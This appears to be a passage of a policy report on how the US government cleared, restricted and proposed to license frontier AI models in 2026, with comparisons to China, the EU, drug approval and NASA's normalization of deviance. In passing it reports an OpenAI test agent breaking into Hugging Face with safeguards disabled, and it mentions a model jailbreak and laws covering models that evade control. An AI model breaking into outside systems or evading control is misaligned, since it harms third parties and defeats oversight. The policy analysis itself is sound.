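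CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6 two days later.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI, however, said it had received approval.

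Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, since the White House had cited no power to enforce its request. But Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier, and the Commerce Department had then imposed export controls, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could harm it more than a short delay would.

The table compares the clearances.

| Decision | What it allowed | Who decided | Legal power | Known criteria | Later versions |
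|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Access for listed organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff | Commerce secretary | Export controls | "Appropriate safeguards" | Commerce could change the list or the licence terms |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 30 June | Access without an export licence | Commerce secretary | Export controls | Diversion risk and Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic must cooperate on protocols for future models |
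| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Access for about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None cited | None published | Wider release followed more tests and talks |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | General release of three versions | OpenAI, after a reported go-ahead that the White House disputes | None cited | None published | No public rule |

Each decision applied to named models, as a one-time permit would. But nobody published a rule on how much a developer could change a model before it needed another decision.

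### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. There is some reason to classify the tests, since developers could train their models to pass a published test, but this does not explain why the government would also withhold the procedure.

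In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework described some of its contents. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

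The limits on employees could restrict internal deployment. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release would be most valuable for these models because their release is irreversible. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, but no developer can recall weights that people have already copied.

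Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's AI model evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies outside the meeting did not know whether the framework covered their models or who the trusted partners were. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework.

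### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies committed to technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", leaving room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

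The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

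The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. The companies also choose their own auditors. An auditor could still find problems that staff have missed or played down, especially with full access to models and records. But the accord does not require companies to wait for the auditor's opinion before training or releasing a model.

Under the accord, auditors will examine how a company manages its models in general, whereas officials examined particular models for the June clearances. This is closer to the checks that come with an operator licence, although the companies need no licence and the government has not promised to act on the auditors' findings.

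### Is this licensing without a law?

No US statute forbids the release of a frontier model, so the administration is right that it does not issue permits as Biber and Ruhl define them. For 18 days in June, however, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to two models, which in practice kept the models from Americans too.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps add up to licensing even if no single step does. According to the think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, the president's officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It warns that they could favour a company in which the president's family has invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration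 was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk", so Anthropic's supporters could not be sure that the June order was only about security.

The charge has three parts, some stronger than others. The claim that the government acted without a statute fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 better than Fable. Lutnick cited a law in Fable's case, and the dispute is about whether he applied it too broadly. Officials cited no law for GPT-5.6.

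The lack of criteria is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not prepare for such a test. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch and still lost its model three days after it. A developer that passes a voluntary test therefore has no assurance that officials will not act against its model later.

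Companies also have little chance to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers. A lawsuit would normally take much longer than 18 days. A company that follows an informal request has even less to challenge, because officials have not formally refused it anything.

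The administration's main defence is that participation is voluntary and that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. It can also cite the danger of the most advanced models, which CIA director John Ratcliffe compared to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. Export controls let Commerce act within days of learning about the jailbreak. A statutory process with hearings and published reasons might have taken weeks, while people kept using a model that officials considered unsafe.

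The need to act quickly could justify an emergency suspension, but it does not explain why the government published no rules afterwards. Even the critics accept that the government should have some power to intervene. The Center for American Progress thinks the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress would put such a power into law.

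### Has the regulator's reach grown?

The government's role in AI model releases grew quickly in the summer of 2026. Commerce began with two models from one company. Within three weeks, a second company restricted its launch without a legal order, and the first made promises about its future models. In July, Google gave the government a cyber model before release, according to Forlini. By August, the administration had a general procedure for reviewing models before release.

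Mayer Brown warned that if remote access to a model counts as an export, the Commerce Department could claim authority over many other cloud services, especially security tools that find software flaws. A company might also need a licence for foreign employees who maintain its AI systems. The authority of ethics boards expanded in a similar way when universities applied rules for medical research to surveys and oral history.

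There is also evidence against steady growth. Trump cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, the framework exempts open models, and the September accord relies on companies and their auditors. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government's reach now depends mainly on how often officials choose to intervene, so companies will find it hard to predict, and a later administration could easily expand it.

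### China's filing system and the EU's duty to notify

China has required clearance for many public AI services since August 2023. Under its interim rules on generative AI, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although the process is called filing, it works much like a permit because officials test the service themselves and can refuse to register it.

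China's criteria are more specific than the American ones. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Much of this testing enforces political censorship, and passing it is weak evidence that a model could not help with a cyberattack. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

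The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has added more since. Approval applies to services offered to the public, not to training runs. An app that uses a registered model through an interface can follow a simpler local registration process, so one full review can support many products.

The EU requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, but they do not have to wait for its approval. They must also test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

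The Commission's main powers under the AI Act apply after a model's release. It can evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce its risks and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has written into law a power similar to the one Commerce improvised against Fable.

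## Proposed laws that would require a permit for training or release

Three bills before the US Congress would give the Commerce Department clear legal power to block dangerous AI models, so it would no longer have to rely on export controls and informal requests. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would have outside organisations check the companies' precautions. None of the bills, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require a permit to start a particular training run.

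### From licensing proposals to bills

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case for regulating such models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capabilities spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or copies a model. They recommended safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to require a license to release a model, and possibly to develop one.

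In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined approval systems like those for drugs, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government then decides, partly on the results, whether to allow the product. They doubted that a simple copy would suit AI. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it, and nobody has a reliable list of the harms to test for.

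Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) came closer to proposing a permit for training. It proposed that developers should get a national authority to approve their safety and security plans before training a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Training that used more than a fixed amount of computation would be illegal until governments agreed internationally to allow it.

Early proposals in Congress were broad. A framework from four senators covered the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A later bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee models, advanced chips and cloud computing. A 2025 Senate bill proposed a federal testing programme and gave officials 360 days to recommend a permanent system. The programme would also develop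 options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

None of these became law, but interest grew quickly in 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a House bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually joined him, and she wrote that Mythos's cyberattack abilities had helped persuade her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their 269-page discussion draft appeared in June, and they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

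Two days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had introduced a rival bill on testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

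### The three bills compared

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

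The table gives the main terms, using the July text for the FRONTIER Act's coverage, penalties and timing. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Plan to release an advanced model | Plan to use a model internally or release it | Size of the developer |
| Unit of approval | A model | A model, which officials can block | None; verifiers assess the developer's safety practices |
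| Who tests or checks | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Internal deployment | Approval applies at release | Testing beforehand | The developer decides under its own published framework |
| Modified models | — | — | Fresh assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| Penalties | — | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
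| Start | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | First rules within 180 days, company frameworks within a year |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three proposals that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. It would give developers a legal process instead of the informal negotiation the White House has offered. Earlier, in September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and he praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

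Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company's staff could use them internally, whereas review under the August framework may come only after internal use has begun. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for mandatory, independent audits.

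The draft also sets binding safety standards and lets the commerce secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the draft's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, described its purpose more modestly, saying companies should be able to show that they have prepared properly before their systems go into wide use.

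### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations to assess whether the largest developers were doing enough about catastrophic risk. An organisation would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

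Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a large risk, and a series of models could each pass while their combined risk grew.

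The bill applies its duties in tiers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must be assessed by a licensed verifier.

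Because a developer must meet both conditions, a start-up that had spent $10 billion on training but earned only $40 million would fall outside both tiers. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a model with dangerous abilities could eventually be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

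The rules for modified models have similar weaknesses. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The definition is partly circular, and it concerns deployment more than training. A developer that made a model much more capable through reinforcement learning, then offered it through the same service as before, could argue that the deployment had not changed. The regulator would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. But the developer's own framework would set out how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the developer would still be the first to judge whether to refer itself to the regulator.

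As written, the enforcement provisions look stronger. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek the daily penalties, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe is imminent. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which would matter even to a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, though perhaps not enough to make it give up a lead over its rivals.

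*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July text creates the bill's regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of the definitions. That official would have to write rules for company frameworks, license the verifiers and decide what counts as a substantial modification, much of it within six months.

### Why none of the bills is a training permit

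All three bills leave the decision to start a training run with the developer. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to changing this. It would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the computing power and other inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

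Such a limit would restrict the size of training runs but not their number, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did for nuclear tests. If CAISI capped the computation for a new model, a developer could still start any number of smaller runs without asking permission. Evaluators inside a company could count its chips and computing hours fairly reliably, but would find it much harder to measure the growth of capabilities, especially those nobody thought to test.

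Not requiring a permit for training makes some sense, since a run is easy to halt and hard to judge in advance. But a model can cause harm before anyone decides to deploy it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July was using two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Requiring approval at release would have been too late to prevent the break-in. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use might not have prevented it either, because the testing itself was the dangerous activity.

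The bills may also take effect too late. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. The emergency power would be available almost immediately, but officials would have to use it without the standards and regular testing that might show when it was needed. All three bills will also expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities.

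### When the reviewer runs out of time

A permit law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under deemed approval, the developer may go ahead. One published plan for AI would let developers ship a model if CAISI did not finish evaluating it in time. This would appeal to companies because a slow agency could not hold up a product indefinitely. The objection is that understaffing would lead to the release of untested models, and the most complicated models would be the most likely to go untested.

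US drug law once worked this way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected or extended the period. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data but could not prove that the drug was dangerous. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962 to require the agency's explicit approval before a drug could be sold.

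Kelsey's success depended on her stubbornness and on a fault she could point to in the paperwork. The United States still uses deemed approval for drug trials, which can normally begin 30 days after a company applies unless the agency orders a hold. A small trial exposes few people and doctors can stop it, whereas a drug on sale can harm thousands before anyone notices. By the same reasoning, deemed approval would be easier to defend for a short, well-contained training run than for publishing a model's weights.

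Suppose CAISI can test four models a month and companies submit six. Under deemed approval, two models a month go out untested. If developers have to wait for an answer, the backlog grows by two a month, and after a year 24 models are waiting, which is six months of testing. Waiting is safer for the public but also gives the government a way to block a model without refusing it. Waits can be long even without a backlog, as they were for WHOI's ocean permit and for launches of nuclear material.

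A deadline is especially risky if the reviewer does not yet have reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that OpenAI's proposals for federal AI law listed obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. It said the most important ones, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress set a review deadline before anyone had developed those methods, deemed approval could become the normal result.

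### Would a licence restrict free speech?

American courts are more suspicious of rules that require permission before publication than of penalties afterwards. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not make a mathematician get an export licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Opponents of AI licensing can argue that a model's weights are code too, and that a regulator who reviews a chatbot's answers is reviewing speech.

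Supporters can reply that a law may regulate what code does, even if the code also expresses something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it. The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than for source code, because people can read and discuss source code but can't read billions of numbers in the same way. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network also has little to do with opinions. Requiring a test of a model's political answers, as China does, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

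The Supreme Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to frontier models, so a permit law's procedure could matter as much as its purpose. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) held that a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them had to prove a film was unprotected, and had to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. If judges applied these requirements to AI, the burden of proof would fall on the regulator, although most safety proposals put it on the developer. An agency without reliable tests could then rarely block a model. Supporters of a permit law would therefore need to persuade the courts that a model is more like a machine than a film.

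### Large firms, small firms and the missing tests

The main economic objection is that licensing protects the companies that can afford it, as Biber and Ruhl said about permits in general. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made some people suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Established companies would also have far more influence than start-ups over how officials wrote the tests.

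Thresholds answer part of this objection. A company that can pay for training with 10^26 operations can probably pay for a review, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. But as computing becomes cheaper, a threshold high enough to spare small firms may also exempt dangerous models. Anthropic's leaked draft suggests another reason to doubt that all large companies want strict licensing. If Hashim is right about the draft, Anthropic was lobbying for weaker rules than Congress had already proposed, despite its reputation for safety.

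The lack of good tests is a harder problem. A drug trial measures specific effects in a defined group of patients, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Critics conclude that a licence would give the public false confidence. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think independent verifiers could handle this problem better than fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so the answer is "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for results.

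Verifiers could update their methods faster than Congress could, but competition may favour whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. To prevent this, the July text includes conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing a licence and annual government reports on the verifiers' independence. These measures work best if failures are frequent and small enough to learn from. A verifier that is wrong about a catastrophic risk may have no failures on its record until the catastrophe happens. Uncertainty about the tests is therefore a reason to require better evidence before a dangerous act, but a regulator would still have to decide when the evidence is good enough.

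### Political abuse and foreign rivals

A government that can refuse permission can use that power to reward friends and punish opponents. Critics of the administration's handling of Fable already fear this. The FRONTIER Act offers limited protection, because the commerce secretary would appoint its regulator and could personally issue emergency orders. A secretary who wanted to pressure a company would have more legal power to do so than Lutnick had in June.

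LawAI responds that legislation should replace the current improvised arrangements as soon as possible, because they gave Anthropic no fair process. The government can already take a model off the market, so a law with published criteria, written reasons and quick access to the courts could make abuse harder. This argument is persuasive only if the law also limits the government's existing powers. Otherwise, a company could meet every requirement of the new permit and still receive an export-control letter.

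The remaining objection is that a US permit would not bind foreign competitors, such as Chinese developers, and Americans could still download Chinese models whose weights are public. If review slowed American companies, it might help less cautious developers catch up. Supporters can answer that unrestricted development also helps rivals if they can steal the results, and that reviewers could require companies to protect model weights better. China also requires developers of many public AI services to pass official tests before launch.

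How long a permit would delay a company depends on what the company may do while it waits. Suppose each review takes 30 days. If the company can use the finished model internally and train its successor in the meantime, the public will get each model about 30 days late, however many models go through review. If staff may not use the model for research until it passes, each review can also delay the next model, and after four reviews the company could be up to 120 days behind. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The SAFE AI Act, which would require testing before internal use, could therefore slow American companies more than the MONITOR Act. It would also give officials a chance to act before a dangerous model began helping to build the next one.

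## How one-time permissions erode, and what has held

Congress could require a permit for every dangerous AI model, and the requirement could still weaken without any change in the law. Officials might approve several models at once, extend deadlines or stop checking conditions. Some permissions for other dangerous activities have eroded in similar ways. The permitted activity grew, or the checks on it weakened, without good evidence that this was safe. The table compares these permissions with others that have held.

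| Case | Unit of approval at the start | Unit later | Who refers | Who decides | Approved and refused | Sanction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear tests | A series (1956), then each atmospheric test (1961) | A fiscal year's tests | The agency that made the weapons | President | More than 1,000 explosions; no known count of refusals | None |
| UK COVID-19 challenge trials | One protocol | One protocol, with amendments | Researchers, who may not start without approval | Ethics committee | Four approved, no known refusals | None |
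| US review of enhanced pathogens, from 2017 | One research project | One research project | Funding agency | Funding agency, after a panel's advice | Two accepted with changes; enhancement work refused in two | None |
| EcoHealth's coronavirus grant | Five years of research | Five more years | EcoHealth, then NIAID | NIAID | Approved and renewed | Bar on federal funding until 2029 |
| Smallpox stocks | Retention for up to three years (1999) | Retention with no end date | The two laboratories, for each experiment | World Health Assembly for the stocks, WHO for experiments | Retention continued every time | None |
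| Japan's Antarctic whaling | One season, 300 minke whales | One season, 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales | Japan | Japan | Every season approved until the 2014 judgment | Court order to revoke permits |
| AI companies' frameworks | One model | One model, under revised rules | The company | The company's leaders | GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra held back | None |
| US clearance of AI models, 2026 | Two named models | Named models, plus promises about future ones | Officials | Commerce secretary, or White House offices by request | Three models cleared, though the White House denies approving one | 18 days of export controls |

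An activity can grow even if each permit still covers the same unit. Japan's whaling permits always covered one season, but its target for minke whales nearly tripled. The small number of refusals does not prove that reviewers were lax, because some researchers removed risky work from their proposals to avoid the pathogen panel. The timing of sanctions is a clearer weakness, since all of them except the export controls on Anthropic's models came years after the work began.

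### Seven routes of erosion

One-time permissions eroded most visibly when presidents went from approving nuclear tests one at a time to approving a whole year's programme. Approving tests together saved both sides effort, since briefing a president on one test takes almost as long as briefing him on a batch, and the laboratories wanted freedom to change their plans. But presidents gave up the chance to learn from one test before approving the next.

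The smallpox virus still exists 27 years after the 1999 deadline for destroying it because permission to keep it was renewed by default. The countries that held it only had to prevent agreement, which is much easier than winning a vote.

A permit's purpose can expand to cover more work if nobody has defined when the work is finished. Critics say Japan's government wanted a reason to keep its whaling fleet working, and that "scientific research" was broad enough to provide one. The incentive to continue can also be unselfish, because researchers can nearly always think of another useful experiment, as they did with smallpox drugs.

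Self-referral can keep a risky project from reaching reviewers. A funder that sent a doubtful pathogen project to the panel gained nothing and risked delaying or losing research it had already judged worthwhile. It could plausibly cite the vague phrase "reasonably anticipated" to justify keeping the decision for itself.

Stop conditions fail when nobody checks them, as happened with EcoHealth's grant. The researchers had an obvious reason not to report a breach, and NIH staff had little to gain from chasing a late report, since a breach would have meant more work and awkward questions about why they had funded the project.

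Urgent exceptions appeal to decision-makers because waiting does immediate harm, while the harm from going ahead is uncertain. The AEC fired 37 nuclear devices in the seven weeks before the 1958 testing halt. During the pandemic, reviewers accepted a challenge trial that Weijer's earlier rule would have forbidden because the disease had no cure. An exception that turns out well is easier to repeat. Urgency can also extend a regulator's reach, as when the Commerce Department stretched its export powers to cover Fable.

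Finally, applicants can pass off a new activity as an amendment to an old one. This lets them avoid reopening questions the reviewer has already settled, and the reviewer may compare each version only with the last. If a trial raised its dose by 10% in each of ten amendments, the final dose would be 2.6 times the original, although no reviewer would have seen an increase of more than 10%. The Oxford COVID-19 trial raised its dose far more than this, but a safety board examined the results before every step. NIAID, by contrast, reissued EcoHealth's terms each year and once left out the stop condition by mistake.

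### How warning signs became normal at NASA

These incentives do not fully explain why careful people accept growing risks. The best-known explanation comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had found erosion of the main seals after 14 of the 24 previous missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

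NASA reviewed every shuttle launch separately. Teams had to defend their assessment of each component before several levels of critics, whose job was to find mistakes. Each flight therefore had something close to a one-time permit, but the level of damage NASA considered acceptable still grew.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents that the managers had followed NASA's rules, although many people blamed them for knowingly putting the schedule before safety. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises her findings. Whenever the seals suffered damage, engineers first treated it as an increased risk, then analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. They judged the next incident against this new standard. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

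She gives three causes. One was within the team responsible for the boosters. Everyone expected some damage because the shuttle was a new, reusable design. The damage seemed to occur at random, and each time engineers found a local cause and fixed it. It would have been more alarming if it had appeared all at once or followed an obvious pattern.

Pressure from outside the team was another cause. NASA had won political support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so a long halt for tests was hard to justify. NASA had also added many procedures, and following all of them reassured the engineers that their conclusions were right.

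Vaughan calls the remaining cause "structural secrecy". The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers depended on each team to tell them which problems mattered. They could challenge the analysis they received but could not easily discover what it had left out. The panel that reviewed American pathogen research was similarly limited, because it saw only the projects funders sent it.

The night before the launch, engineers at the booster contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence during a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the line, overruled their engineers and came back to recommend launching. The NASA staff on the call did not know that the engineers still objected. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted the damage from all the launches against temperature and found a clear link. The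 engineers could have made this chart from the data they had, but they had not thought to.

The pattern recurred with Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem a few months before the accident. At a lunch later, a woman told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

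### How strong is the evidence for normalization?

Research on near misses, in which luck helps prevent a disaster, supports part of Vaughan's account. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a related study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take greater risks.

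Between 1990 and 2007, airlines learned from near misses of a kind that had already caused accidents, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). They were more likely to fail to learn from other near misses. New technologies produce more of these unfamiliar warnings, because nobody yet knows which faults lead to accidents.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and other dangerous workplaces. The papers repeatedly mentioned pressure to produce, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences. But 21 of them used secondary data, seven others were case studies, and the review's model of the process is untested. Studies of accidents also start from a disaster and work backwards, so they cannot show how often organisations tolerate a fault without an accident,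 or notice it and fix it.

Ethics committees kept their approvals narrow in the UK's COVID-19 trials, but they can also miss risks. In 2006, a drug trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London left six healthy volunteers critically ill. Hedgecoe (2013) concluded in *A deviation from standard design?* that the company running the trial and the committee that approved it both took a risky dosing method for granted because it had become normal in the field. An independent committee may therefore share the applicants' blind spots, especially if its members come from the same profession.

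Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's account of Challenger persuasive but thought her emphasis on rule-following tended to "assume what needs to be proven". People can follow rules and still know that they are taking an unreasonable risk. Vaughan also had limited access to what happened inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest.

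Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejected Vaughan's description of the Challenger disaster as a mistake. He pointed to her own evidence that NASA's leaders had deliberately weakened the agency's internal safety system and cut spending on tests. They had also chosen a booster design that ranked last of four for engineering quality. In his view, these were choices, and better ones would have prevented the deaths.

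The disagreement affects how well penalties can protect a permit. Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment will not change much if people sincerely believe they are within the rules. It might work, though, if managers knowingly trade safety for speed. The evidence from NASA suggests that both happened, with engineers making honest misjudgements and leaders making deliberate cuts.

Vaughan doubts that reorganisation can prevent such mistakes. Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, accept her account of what happened but think engineers can learn to notice when a series of small, reasonable decisions has created a precedent they would never have accepted as a single step.

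### Promises that are costly to keep

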